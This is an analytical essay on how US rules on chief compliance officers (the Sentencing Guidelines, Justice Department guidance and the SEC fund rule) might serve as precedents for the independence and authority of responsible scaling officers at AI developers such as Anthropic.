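# Chief compliance officer independence as a precedent for AI responsible scaling officers

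## What compliance officers and AI safety officers do

A chief compliance officer (CCO) runs a company's programme to prevent and detect breaches of law. Banks, hospitals and investment funds commonly have one. Since 2023, some developers of advanced AI have given a person or a committee the similar task of making sure the company follows its own published policy on catastrophic risks. Titles vary, so "AI safety officer" here means anyone a developer designates to apply such a policy.

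Both kinds of officer must sometimes tell executives to stop. A compliance officer may have to object to a lucrative product, and an AI safety officer may have to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs. These executives have usually hired the officer. They also set the officer's pay, can fire the officer, and run the departments whose data the officer needs to detect problems. This dependence gives the officer good reason to object weakly or late.

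US law has dealt with this difficulty for more than thirty years. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) traces the American approach to November 1991, when federal guidelines began letting judges reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme. After the mutual fund scandals of 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, went further and barred a fund's managers from dismissing its CCO on their own. AI developers have written the rules for their safety officers largely by themselves, in about three years. Whether the older arrangements are a good model for AI developers depends on how similar the two jobs are and how well those arrangements work.

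### The compliance officer and the neighbouring posts

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), which federal judges consult when they sentence a convicted company, defines a compliance and ethics programme as "a program designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct". Most compliance officers have a wider brief. The Basel Committee's *Compliance functions* (2026), guidance for banks from an international body of bank supervisors, extends the brief to regulations, industry standards and the bank's internal code of conduct. Compliance officers therefore already police some rules that their own employers wrote, which matters for the comparison with AI.

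Compliance work is mostly routine. Compliance staff advise senior managers on what the rules require, train employees, write manuals, test whether people follow procedures and investigate suspected breaches. They report what they find and whether anyone has fixed it. If a bank has a new-products committee, the Basel Committee wants compliance staff to sit on it so they can object before a launch. The Basel Committee also expects them to work closely with the business units they monitor, because problems are easier to deal with early. On this view, independence consists of safeguards for the officer and does not require distance from the business.

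The general counsel, one of three posts close to the compliance officer's, is the company's chief lawyer, who advises it and defends its position. In some banks the legal department tells management what the law requires, while the compliance department checks whether staff do it. The two tasks can conflict, because a lawyer may have to argue that a doubtful practice is lawful while a compliance officer should be investigating it. In November 2023 the inspector general of the US health department issued voluntary guidance on this for health care companies. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), the compliance officer should neither lead nor report to the legal or financial departments, and should not supervise the general counsel or the chief financial officer. Compliance Today (2024) quotes the same guidance as saying that the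 officer should report "directly to the CEO or the board", so a company can follow it fully and still have the chief executive as the compliance officer's boss.

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive who measures and limits the risks a firm, usually a bank, takes on. These risks are mostly legal, since a bank's loans can ruin it even if it breaks no law. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) recommends that the board decide in advance how much risk the bank will bear, and that the CRO support the board in this decision, turn it into specific limits and monitor whether the business stays within them. If the bank cannot yet manage the risks of a new product, it should delay the product. In this respect, an AI safety officer is more like a CRO than a CCO, because the job is to measure a danger that arises from lawful activity and compare it with thresholds set in advance.

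Internal auditors check whether everyone else's controls work, including the compliance department's. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, publishes principles that require auditors to be independent of what they audit and able to report their findings directly to the board. In what bankers call the "three lines of defence", business units own the risks they take, risk and compliance staff monitor those risks, and auditors review both groups' work.

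All of these people ultimately answer to a board of directors, the body that supervises management. The Sentencing Guidelines use the term "governing authority", which means the board or, if a company has none, its highest governing body. In many countries executives may sit on the board, and the chief executive may chair it. A right to address the board is less useful in that case, because the officer may have to criticise the chief executive in a meeting that the chief executive runs. Independent directors are therefore important. They are board members with no management post and no disqualifying financial tie to the company or its manager. The Basel Committee's requirement is broader, asking that no undue influence, including political influence or that of an owner, impede the director's judgment.

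### Safety frameworks and the Responsible Scaling Officer

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It commonly names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and describes what the developer will do once a model has them. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). One threshold in the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models past that threshold, the company plans to maintain security controls and filters that block dangerous requests, control who may bypass the filters, and have testers continually try to break them.

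Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for implementing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The RSO and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and, based on it, how models may be developed and deployed. The first two RSOs were both co-founders and senior executives, according to Anthropic's October 2024 announcement.

When compliance officers meet resistance, they can usually point to a prosecutor or regulator who may one day ask questions, whereas AI safety officers can point primarily to a promise that the company made and can amend. Anthropic, for example, describes its policy as voluntary and revised it eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Where outside rules are weaker, an officer's influence must rest more on their position within the company. The difference is only partial, because compliance officers also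 enforce internal codes, and statutes now cover some of the same ground as AI companies' policies. Anthropic mentions one such statute, California's SB 53 on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and addresses its requirements in separate documents.

### Five tests of an officer's position

That position has several parts, and few of them are clear from a job title. The first is who appoints the officer and who directs the work. An officer's reporting line is the person or body that gives the directions, judges the performance and sets the pay. Board access is the right to speak to directors without going through management, and an officer may have it while taking daily orders from the chief executive. An officer has removal protection if a rule prevents management from dismissing him or her on its own. Pay and resources should be considered separately, partly because a board can take decisions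 about pay away from the officer's immediate boss, and partly because an officer whom nobody can dismiss may still have no staff. The last part is whether the officer can stop a decision or only advise against it.

The Basel Committee's recommendations for banks show how far two senior officers in one company can differ on these tests.

| Test | Chief risk officer | Head of compliance |
|---|---|---|
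| Appointment and direction | Board or its risk committee approves the appointment; the officer reports directly to it | Board approves the selection; the normal reporting line runs to senior management |
| Board access | Unrestricted, with the option of meeting when no executive directors are present | Direct access when necessary; a meeting at least once a year may be useful |
| Removal | Board or risk committee approves it; the bank discloses it publicly and discusses the reasons with its supervisor | Bank informs the board and its supervisor of the departure and the reasons |
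| Pay and resources | Board or risk committee reviews and approves pay and budget | Pay should not depend on the results of the business line the officer oversees; resources should be sufficient |
| Power to stop a decision | Some banks give the officer a veto over loans | Right to investigate and to report findings |

The two roles differ most in their protection against removal. Directors who must approve a dismissal can block it. If they only receive notice and an explanation, they can question the decision, but the officer has probably left by then. Having to notify the board may still deter a chief executive who would rather not answer its questions, and having to notify an outside supervisor adds to the deterrent. Most AI developers have no equivalent of the bank supervisor, which has continuing powers over the bank and learns the reasons for a dismissal whether or not the officer wants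 to make them public.

National authorities decide how to apply these recommendations, and the Committee allows small banks to combine posts that large ones should keep separate. The U.S. Sentencing Commission likewise lets a small organisation use its existing staff for compliance work. Some AI developers were small when they first designated a safety officer, which may explain why they gave the role to an executive who already had another full-time job. Having been small then is a poor reason to keep that arrangement once a company has thousands of employees.

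### Independence and authority

The five tests measure independence and authority. Independence is freedom from pressure, so that the officer can reach and voice an unwelcome conclusion without being punished for it. Authority is the power to decide. Appointment, board access, removal and pay mainly affect independence, while the power to stop a decision is a form of authority. Resources affect both, because an officer without staff cannot investigate independently or ensure that a decision is carried out.

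An officer can have independence without authority, or the reverse. Internal auditors often have a good deal of independence, but they can only report problems, not halt a product. A senior executive who must approve every product launch has that authority, but may never dare to use it if the chief executive can dismiss them at any time. People discussing AI governance can easily lose this distinction, as they tend to call an officer "powerful" for having a formal right to approve releases and "independent" for having a line to the board.

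Authority can even damage independence. The Basel Committee gives the example of a chief risk officer (CRO) who sits on the committee that approves a bank's loans. Membership gives the CRO useful information about the risks the bank is taking on, but if a loan later goes bad, the CRO has to criticise a decision they helped to make. Some banks have found it better to give the CRO a veto but no power to approve loans. An AI safety officer who approves the release of a model faces the same conflict if evidence later shows that the risk assessment was wrong. The remedy may be harder to apply at an AI company, though, because declining to veto a model that everyone in the company is waiting for looks very much like approving it.

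### What the evidence can show

The most accessible evidence consists of statutes, regulations and official guidance, which establish what rights an officer has on paper and what a company stands to lose by ignoring them, but not whether executives behave differently as a result. Grilli and colleagues counted 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced in the thirty years after the guidelines took effect, and just 11 of them received a lower culpability score for having an effective compliance programme. Courts have seldom given the reward that the guidelines offer, so if the guidelines changed corporate behaviour, they must have done so in some other way. The figure does not show that compliance programmes fail, because almost nine in ten of these organisations had no programme, most had fewer than fifty employees, and a company whose programme prevented the crime would not have been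 counted.

Company documents are the main source on AI safety officers. They record what a developer has promised and occasionally which shortcomings it admits. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, that some tests had lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its shortcomings, but it chose which ones to report and assessed their severity itself, and outsiders cannot learn from the list whether the RSO ever refused an executive anything.

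Theoretical work, mostly from economics and law, explains why an officer with secure tenure might speak up, or why executives might respond by telling that officer less. It can expose a hidden assumption in a proposal, but measuring the size of an effect requires quantitative studies, which compare many firms to test whether those with stronger officers take fewer risks or commit fewer violations. These comparisons are hard to interpret because firms choose their officers. A cautious bank may appoint a strong CRO because it is cautious, and its existing caution would then look like an effect of the appointment. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning conditions at random, but they replace a real career and a real boss with a short task.

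Official inquiries into corporate failures provide the closest view of events, because investigators with legal powers can read the emails and establish who warned whom and what the executives did next. But inquiries begin only after a disaster, so they miss the officer who quietly talked a chief executive out of something, and a reader who relied on them alone would underrate such officers. The record at AI companies is the most direct evidence on AI safety officers, but also the most limited. It covers a few years and a handful of firms, and much of it comes from people who left in anger or from their former employers.

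## What the Sentencing Guidelines and the Justice Department ask for

Outside certain regulated industries, an American company has no general legal duty to employ a compliance officer, but two federal texts give it reasons to do so. Chapter Eight of the Sentencing Guidelines sets out how judges should calculate a convicted company's fine, and Justice Department guidance lists what prosecutors should consider before charging or settling with a company. Both matter because, under federal criminal law, a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit while acting for it. Chapter Eight covers every kind of organisation, so an AI developer has the same incentive as a bank, though only for federal crimes.

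### The board, the executive and the officer

Section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) sets seven minimum requirements for an effective compliance programme. Most concern the programme's content, such as training, monitoring and discipline. Paragraph (b)(2) divides responsibility for the programme among the board, senior management and whoever runs it from day to day.

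The board must know what the programme contains and how it operates, and must exercise reasonable oversight of its implementation and effectiveness. High-level personnel must ensure that the company has an effective programme, and the company must give at least one specific person among them overall responsibility for it. The Commission defines high-level personnel as people with substantial control over the organisation or a substantial role in making its policy, including directors, executive officers and the heads of major units.

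Day-to-day responsibility goes to specific individuals, who may be more junior. They report periodically to senior management and, "as appropriate", to the board or one of its committees. The company must give them adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or committee. If someone else holds overall responsibility, the day-to-day officer should typically brief the board at least once a year. A company could apparently meet these terms with a CCO in senior management who holds both overall and day-to-day responsibility, or with a manager two levels down who works for the general counsel.

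Paragraph (b)(2) is clear about board access but leaves most other matters to the company. It requires adequate resources and "appropriate authority," but the Commission doesn't specify how much is adequate or define the authority, and nothing suggests that the authority must include the power to stop a transaction. The paragraph also has no rule on who appoints the officer, sets the officer's pay or may dismiss the officer.

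Other provisions fill some of these gaps. Large companies must generally devote more formal operations and greater resources to compliance than small ones, where the directors may run the programme themselves. Failure to follow industry practice or the standards in an applicable regulation weighs against a company at sentencing, so ignoring the SEC's stricter rule on CCOs could also count against an investment fund. The closest the guideline comes to protecting compliance officers from removal is its requirement that companies have a system through which employees can report possible crimes without fear of retaliation. Compliance officers are employees, so a company that fired one for reporting a fraud would struggle to argue that its programme was effective.

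### How the officer entered the guidelines

The Commission developed these requirements gradually. Grilli and colleagues trace the idea of rewarding compliance programmes to hearings that followed a set of discussion papers in July 1988. Under a draft of November 1990, a company would not ordinarily qualify if compliance staff, or anyone with substantial managerial authority, had known about the violation. When the guidelines took effect a year later, the criteria for a programme appeared only in the commentary. They called for senior people with overall responsibility, but not for a day-to-day officer with a right to see the board.

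That officer was added to the guidelines in 2004. The Commission had formed a 15-member advisory group in February 2002 to review the rules for organisations. Five months later, Congress responded to the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which directed the Commission to make sure the guidelines were sufficient to deter corporate crime. The advisory group reported in October 2003 that the guidelines had encouraged companies to set up programmes, but that companies needed more guidance on what made one effective. In its *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight* (2004), the Commission therefore moved the criteria into a separate guideline and strengthened them. It defined the board's duties more precisely, extended compulsory training to the upper levels of the company, and added a duty to promote a culture of ethical conduct.

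Jackson and Grilli's *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* counts only two comprehensive revisions in the guidelines' first twenty years. The second came in 2010 and mainly concerned the reward for having a programme. Paragraph (b)(2) reads the same in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2010) as in the latest manual, from November 2025. The Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, raise the base fines to account for inflation but leave the compliance criteria and the reward unchanged.

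### Three points off the culpability score

A judge begins with a base fine, which reflects the seriousness of the offence. It is the largest of an amount from a table, the company's gain from the offence, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, starting at five points. Senior involvement in the offence adds between one and five points, depending on the company's size. A recent record of similar misconduct, violating a court order and obstructing justice also add points. Under §8C2.5(f), the judge subtracts three points if the company had an effective compliance programme when the offence occurred. The final score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which the judge applies to the base fine to get the range for the fine.

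A company loses the three points if it learns of an offence and unreasonably delays reporting it to the authorities. It also normally loses them if any of its high-level personnel participated in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. The same applies to senior people in a unit of 200 or more employees where the offence took place, and to the people responsible for the compliance programme. If the company has fewer than 200 employees, or the person involved had substantial discretion but was not at the top, the judge only presumes that the programme was ineffective, and the company may try to prove otherwise.

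Under the Guidelines, someone condones an offence if they know of it and take no reasonable steps to prevent or end it, and is wilfully ignorant if they fail to investigate when the known circumstances would lead a reasonable person to do so. A CCO who discovers a fraud and keeps quiet to save their job can therefore make the company lose its credit, which gives directors a financial reason to want an officer who speaks up.

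Senior involvement is common among convicted companies. Grilli and colleagues found that 58.3 per cent of those sentenced under the fine provisions received extra points for involvement in the crime or tolerance of it, although the usual increase was the single point that applies to small organisations. If involvement at the top always cancelled the credit, a company would gain little at sentencing from an officer able to catch its own executives. In 2010 the Commission dealt with this problem by creating an exception for companies of any size. A company with senior involvement can still earn the three points if it meets all of these conditions:

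- The people with operational responsibility for the programme have direct reporting obligations to the board or to a committee of it, such as the audit committee.
- The programme detected the offence before anyone outside the company discovered it, or before such a discovery was reasonably likely.
- The company promptly reported the offence to the appropriate government authorities.
- Nobody with operational responsibility for the programme participated in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it.

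A note in the commentary defines "direct reporting obligations". The officer must have "express authority to communicate personally" with the board or committee, both promptly on any matter involving actual or potential criminal conduct and at least once a year on the programme's implementation and effectiveness.

The phrase describes a form of board access, and the officer's reporting line may still run to the chief executive. The note also does not require the chief executive to leave the room when the officer speaks to the board. The officer's authority to do so must be express, so an informal open-door custom is probably not enough. The officer must also be able to speak in person, so the general counsel cannot insist on delivering the message instead.

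How much weight such notes will carry is in some doubt, because in October 2026 the Supreme Court heard argument on whether judges should defer to the Commission's commentary. According to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*, the justices seemed sceptical of the case against deference. If they accepted it anyway, judges could decide for themselves what a direct reporting obligation is, and some might expect a real reporting line.

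### What the credit is worth

A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees and a base fine of $20 million. An executive officer took part in the offence, which adds four points to the starting five, and no other factor applies. At a score of nine, the multipliers are 1.80 and 3.60, so the range is $36 million to $72 million. If the company meets all the conditions of the exception, its score falls to six and the multipliers fall to 1.20 and 2.40. This lowers both ends of the range by a third, to $24 million and $48 million.

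This calculation leaves out a separate credit of up to five points for reporting the offence, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility. A company that qualifies for the exception must have detected the offence early and reported it promptly, so it can often earn those five points too.

| Credits | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1.80 to 3.60 | $36–72 million |
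| Compliance programme only | 6 | 1.20 to 2.40 | $24–48 million |
| Self-reporting only | 4 | 0.80 to 1.60 | $16–32 million |
| Both | 1 | 0.20 to 0.40 | $4–8 million |

The programme saves this company $12 million at the bottom of the range and $24 million at the top, whether or not it also receives the self-reporting credit. That saving is a third of the fine without the credit and three quarters with it. The exception is all or nothing, so a company that met every other condition but had never given its compliance officer the express right to address the board would lose the whole amount. Granting that right takes only a paragraph in a board resolution, so the incentive is strong, at least for a company that expects ever to need the exception.

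Few companies face sums like these. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports a median fine of $500,000 for fiscal year 2025 and an average of about $38 million, so a few very large fines make up most of the total.

### Eleven companies in thirty years

Of the 4,946 organisations that courts sentenced, 11 had earned the credit by 2021. A better comparison is with the 2,421 organisations to which judges applied the fine provisions, because those provisions exclude environmental offences and several other common kinds, and do not matter if a company plainly cannot pay. The 11 make up about half of one per cent of that smaller group. In fiscal year 2025, one organisation out of 36 had an effective programme.

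Grilli and colleagues found that ten of the 11 organisations were private and six had fewer than fifty employees. Seven had received extra points for involvement in the crime or tolerance of it. None had itself reported the offence to the authorities. The 2010 exception requires a prompt report unless the company reasonably concluded that no offence had occurred, so it seems that no company had earned the credit through the exception by the end of fiscal year 2021. The court papers contain too little detail to show how the 11 programmes met the criteria or what position the compliance officers held.

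The low count is poor evidence against compliance programmes because it leaves out companies whose programmes prevented a crime. It also leaves out any company that had a good programme, suffered a crime anyway and persuaded prosecutors not to bring charges, or to defer them while it met the terms of an agreement. Prosecutors have counted compliance programmes in a company's favour since 1999, so some of the best programmes never come before a judge. If strong programmes stopped most crimes and prosecutors declined most of the remaining cases, the sentencing data would contain almost no strong programmes, just as they would if hardly any company had one.

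The bias also undermines the Commission's suggestion that the lack of an effective programme may contribute to prosecutions. The Commission bases this on how few convicted organisations had a programme of any kind, but it has no comparison group of companies that were not prosecuted. Most of the convicted organisations were very small, and businesses of that size may seldom have a formal programme whether or not they break the law. In fiscal year 2021, 58 per cent of convicted organisations had some sort of programme, the only year in which the share exceeded half. That could reflect wider adoption, a different mix of defendants or many programmes that failed.

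Because a company can expect little credit for its compliance program from a sentencing judge, a rational board would value its compliance officer mainly for preventing crimes and for the effect on prosecutors.

### The prosecutors' questions

In 1999 Eric Holder, then the deputy attorney general, told federal prosecutors to consider the existence and adequacy of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge the company. The Justice Department later added this instruction to its manual for prosecutors. Since 2017 it has also published questions to help prosecutors judge a programme. The current version is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024).

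The document is organised around three questions for prosecutors: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors consider the programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. A company can therefore benefit from strengthening its officer's position after a crime has come to light, whereas the three-point credit at sentencing depends on the programme that existed when the crime occurred.

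The Justice Department considers an officer's independence under its question about good faith. Since 2020, that question has included whether the programme has enough resources and power to function. The department goes into more detail on independence than the Commission does, as a comparison on the five tests of an officer's position shows.

| Test | U.S. Sentencing Commission | U.S. Department of Justice |
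|---|---|---|
| Appointment and direction | A senior person has overall responsibility | Where is the compliance department in the company, whom does it report to, and does its head have other jobs? |
| Board access | Direct access; for the 2010 exception, express authority to speak to the board | How often do compliance staff meet directors, and are senior managers present? |
| Removal | No rule | How high is staff turnover in compliance? |
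| Pay and resources | Adequate resources; no rule on pay | How do pay, rank and resources compare with those of other important departments? |
| Power to stop a decision | "Appropriate authority" | Has the company stopped or changed deals because compliance staff objected? |

The question about whether compliance officers have stopped or changed any deals is probably the most useful of these, because a company can't invent a history of abandoned contracts as easily as it can redraw its organisation chart. An officer who has never stopped or changed a deal may have worked in an unusually careful company or may have learned not to object, and a prosecutor can ask for the emails to find out which. It would also be good to ask an AI developer whether its responsible scaling officer has stopped or changed any model releases.

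The Justice Department asks whether managers attend the officer's meetings with directors. This also goes beyond the Sentencing Commission's definition of direct reporting obligations, which allows the chief executive to attend every meeting.

The Justice Department says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula. It assigns no fixed score to the answers, and prosecutors adapt the questions to the company's size, industry and risks. This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed rule because a company cannot satisfy a prosecutor by copying a standard job description, but it also makes the reward hard to predict. A chief executive deciding today whether to give the CCO private meetings with the board cannot know how much those meetings will help the company in a negotiation several years from now.

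### Certifications by the officer

The department has also tried to strengthen compliance officers through its settlements with companies. Kenneth Polite, the head of its Criminal Division, was a former CCO of a large company, as Grilli and colleagues noted in 2022. In March of that year he announced that prosecutors would consider requiring both the chief executive and the CCO to certify in writing, at the end of a settlement's term, that the compliance programme was reasonably designed and implemented to detect and prevent violations of the law. Glencore, a commodities trader that pleaded guilty to bribery charges that May, was among the first companies to accept this requirement.

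Polite presented the certificates as a way to empower CCOs. The argument has some force, because if the company needs the officer's signature, executives have a reason to provide the data and staff the officer asks for and will find a threat not to sign hard to ignore. Many compliance officers were less enthusiastic, because a false statement to the government is a crime and they would be certifying a programme that others control.

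Which effect is stronger depends on how secure the officer's job is. An officer whom only the board can remove can refuse to sign and explain why. If the chief executive can replace the officer before the deadline, the threat of refusal is weaker, although a sudden departure just before the signing date would probably draw prosecutors' attention. The certificates apply only to companies that have already settled a criminal case.

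### Artificial intelligence, and what is in force

The September 2024 revision added questions about AI. In March 2024, Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, had announced that prosecutors would consider how companies reduce the risk of misusing AI. A speech published in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance* introduced the changes. Prosecutors now ask how a company assesses whether AI affects its ability to comply with criminal law, who governs the use of AI, and what controls keep it reliable and limited to its intended purpose. They also ask how the company guards against deliberate misuse by insiders and what standard of human decision-making it judges the AI against.

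These questions apply to companies that use AI, whether or not they build it. They would cover an AI developer on the same terms as a bank whose employees used a chatbot to forge approvals. They do not call for an AI safety officer, and they address the dangers of a developer's models only where those dangers involve breaking the law.

Other additions may matter more to a developer's safety staff. Mondaq's *Anticorruption and FCPA Enforcement Takeaways and Lessons Heading Into 2025* reports that prosecutors now pay attention to whether companies encourage internal whistleblowers and whether compliance staff have enough access to data. Prosecutors also now ask whether a company spends far more on technology to find business opportunities than on technology to detect risks, a comparison many AI developers would find uncomfortable.

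The 2024 version appears to be the latest. In spring 2026 Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* reported that it still guided prosecutors' assessments. The policy around it has changed more. On 10 March 2026 the department issued its first corporate crime enforcement policy to cover all its divisions except antitrust, according to Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The new policy largely follows one from May 2025. Its main promise, according to Manatt's *DOJ's First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy*, is that prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates and puts things right promptly, unless certain aggravating circumstances exist.

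This should make an officer who finds problems early more valuable, because a company cannot disclose what it has not detected. It may further reduce the value of the sentencing credit, since the companies best placed to earn it will more often avoid conviction. If prosecutors bring fewer corporate cases overall, as the title of the Mondaq article implies, executives have less to fear from either text.

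### When a company dismisses the officer

Under both texts, a compliance officer's independence counts in the company's favor after misconduct has occurred, but neither text forbids the company from dismissing the officer. If a chief executive fires a CCO who has objected to a profitable contract, neither text makes the dismissal unlawful, reverses it or entitles the officer to compensation. Other law may protect the officer. A whistleblower statute may provide a claim, and at an investment fund the SEC's rule would have prevented management from dismissing the officer on its own.

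The dismissal can cost the company money only if the contract involves a crime and the authorities discover it and pursue the company. A prosecutor may then treat the dismissal as a sign of bad faith, or a judge may find that the programme was ineffective and withhold the three points. Judges can also order a convicted company to build a proper programme, and did so in about a fifth of cases between 2000 and 2021. This can all take years, and the company pays the fine. The chief executive who wanted the contract gets it immediately and may have left by the time of the trial.

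A developer that dismisses its AI safety officer for opposing the release of a dangerous but lawful model has usually committed no offence for a prosecutor to charge or a judge to sentence. Its treatment of the officer may therefore never come before either of them.

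## The SEC fund rule: an officer whom management cannot remove

The SEC's Rule 38a-1, which mutual funds have had to follow since October 2004, prohibits anyone from removing a fund's CCO without the approval of the fund's board. The rule applies whether or not anyone has committed a crime, and it does not rely on the prospect of a smaller fine. The SEC explained its reasons in the December 2003 release adopting the rule, *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*.

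### The fund and its adviser

A mutual fund pools investors' money. It has its own shareholders and board of directors, but typically no employees. A separate company, the fund adviser, manages the money for a fee and usually employs the people who run the fund. Other firms sell the fund's shares (the principal underwriter), handle its paperwork (the administrator) and process investors' orders (the transfer agent).

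The adviser's interests can conflict with those of the investors, who lose money if the adviser charges an inflated fee or favours another client at the fund's expense. The directors, whom shareholders elect, are responsible for protecting the investors. They approve the adviser's contract and must ensure that assets with no ready market price are priced fairly. When the SEC adopted the rule, people with ties to the adviser could hold at most 60 per cent of the board seats, and a fund needed a majority of independent directors to use many of the SEC's exemptions. But directors do not work at the adviser's offices, and they heard about compliance through the management of the adviser and the other firms.

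### What went wrong in 2003

A fund must sell and buy back its shares at the next price it calculates after receiving an order. In late trading, a favoured investor orders after the fund has set the day's price but still gets that price, and so can profit from news that has come out since. Market timing is rapid buying and selling, often to exploit prices that are out of date. For example, if good news arrives after the Tokyo market closes, a fund that still values its Japanese shares at the closing prices will sell its own shares too cheaply, and the trader who buys them will profit at the expense of the fund's long-term investors.

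The SEC had proposed a compliance rule in 2003, before cases of both practices came to light that September. It then found that advisers' staff, sometimes including senior executives, had traded in these ways or helped others do so. Compliance staff and portfolio managers had sometimes noticed and objected, but some advisers let the trading continue because they had other business with the investors. The SEC thought the overruled compliance staff may have had no access to the fund's directors or felt unable to approach them.

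These people's own managers already knew about the trading, so more training or a longer manual would not have helped. The SEC therefore made the final rule stricter than its proposal. It added requirements that the board approve the officer's pay and any removal, and it prohibited attempts to coerce or mislead the officer. Some fund management companies wanted to keep the existing system, in which several compliance managers worked for different firms and the board approved none of them. The SEC refused, saying that this system had contributed to the scandals.

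### The rule, clause by clause

Rule 38a-1 requires a fund to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of federal securities law. The policies must cover oversight of the adviser and the other main service providers. The board must approve them, and the fund must review them at least once a year. A fund violates the rule just by having inadequate policies, so the SEC can act before investors lose money.

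The fund must then designate one individual to administer the policies. The rule's text as of January 2025, which FindLaw reproduces, contains all the protections the SEC described in 2003.

The board must approve the compliance officer's appointment and pay, including any bonus, and so must a majority of the independent directors. On a board with six independent directors and four connected to the adviser, the four could win a vote of the whole board with two allies, but they would still lack a majority of the independent directors. The SEC told boards to make sure that managers were not withholding a customary bonus or cost-of-living increase to punish an officer for reporting a compliance failure or pursuing one aggressively.

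The same two majorities must approve the officer's removal, and the board can also remove the officer on its own initiative at any time. The rule therefore protects the officer from the adviser but not from the directors. It offers little protection if the directors habitually accept the adviser's recommendations.

At least once a year, the officer must give the board a written report on how the policies of the fund and its service providers have operated, what has changed and what should change. The report must list each "material compliance matter", which means anything about compliance that the directors would reasonably need to know to do their job. Violations of securities law, breaches of the firms' own policies and weaknesses in those policies can all qualify. The SEC first proposed including only matters that had led to corrective action, but it dropped this limit because a firm could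 have avoided reporting a failure by not correcting it. The officer must report serious problems to the board without waiting for the annual report.

The officer must also meet the independent directors at least once a year without management or the other directors, although the independent directors' lawyer may attend. Many boards see the officer alone at every regular board meeting, according to *Board Oversight of Fund Compliance* (2009), a guide from the Independent Directors Council, the directors' group within the funds' trade association. Some also name a director to speak with the officer between meetings, in a few cases more than once a week. When private meetings are routine, an officer with bad news does not have to alert the adviser by asking for one.

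The rule bars officers, directors and employees of the fund, its adviser or its principal underwriter, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the CCO in the performance of duties under the rule. The SEC based this clause on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on improperly influencing auditors. The clause does not name administrators, even though an administrator may employ the CCO.

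Judged by the five tests of an officer's position, the rule is strong on appointment, board access, removal and pay. It sets no minimum for staff or budget and does not give the officer power to stop a trade or a new product. The SEC wrote, in its explanation of the rule but not in the rule itself, that the officer should have enough seniority and authority to make others follow the policies.

### Why the officer may work for the adviser

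After the scandals, the SEC chose not to require every fund to employ its own CCO because it thought this would make the officer weaker. A fund with no employees has no trading desk or office, so an officer who worked only for the fund would see little firsthand and would depend on the adviser's senior managers for information. Those managers would also be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a business decision. The officer would still need office space and support staff, and investors would bear the cost of the salary. The SEC therefore expected the officer to often be an employee of the adviser or administrator, and probably that firm's own CCO.

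The SEC acknowledged that a fund's chief compliance officer might have conflicting duties, and it relied on the board's sole power to remove the officer as the safeguard. An officer who hid a serious failure from the directors would risk dismissal. Hiding it could also end the officer's career, because another board would be unlikely to approve the appointment. If one did, the SEC's staff would examine that fund more closely.

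This argument holds only if the directors eventually find out. They depend on the officer for much of what they know, so an officer who stays silent to please the adviser may be safe from the board until an SEC examiner, a journalist or another employee discovers the problem. But the adviser sees the officer every day and notices at once when the officer becomes inconvenient.

The adviser also keeps several ways to reward or punish an officer it employs. The rule restricts removal of the officer from "his or her responsibilities" and does not mention the employment contract. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *The Board/CCO Relationship* (2015), guidance from an association of independent directors, likewise describes the board's power over a shared officer as authority to dismiss that person "as CCO to the fund". If an adviser fired the officer against the board's wishes, the officer might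 keep the fund post but would lose the adviser's salary and easy access to its traders. An adviser that did this in retaliation might well violate the ban on coercion, and it would have to face directors who vote on its contract. Still, the rule gives the officer no express right to get the job back.

Management can weaken the officer more easily than it can remove them. The adviser typically pays the compliance staff who help the officer, and the rule requires no vote to cut their number. The officer may report day to day to the adviser's general counsel, and boards assessing the officer's work sometimes ask the adviser's managers for their opinion. The Forum tells officers who cannot get enough resources from the adviser to raise the matter with the board, which can then negotiate. The board may agree that the fund will pay part of a compliance employee's salary, if the adviser's contract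 allows it.

Boards also have less control over pay in practice than the rule implies. The Forum notes that the officer's pay generally has to fit the adviser's pay scale. Paying the officer more than colleagues earn may cause resentment among the people whose cooperation the officer needs, and paying less may drive the officer away.

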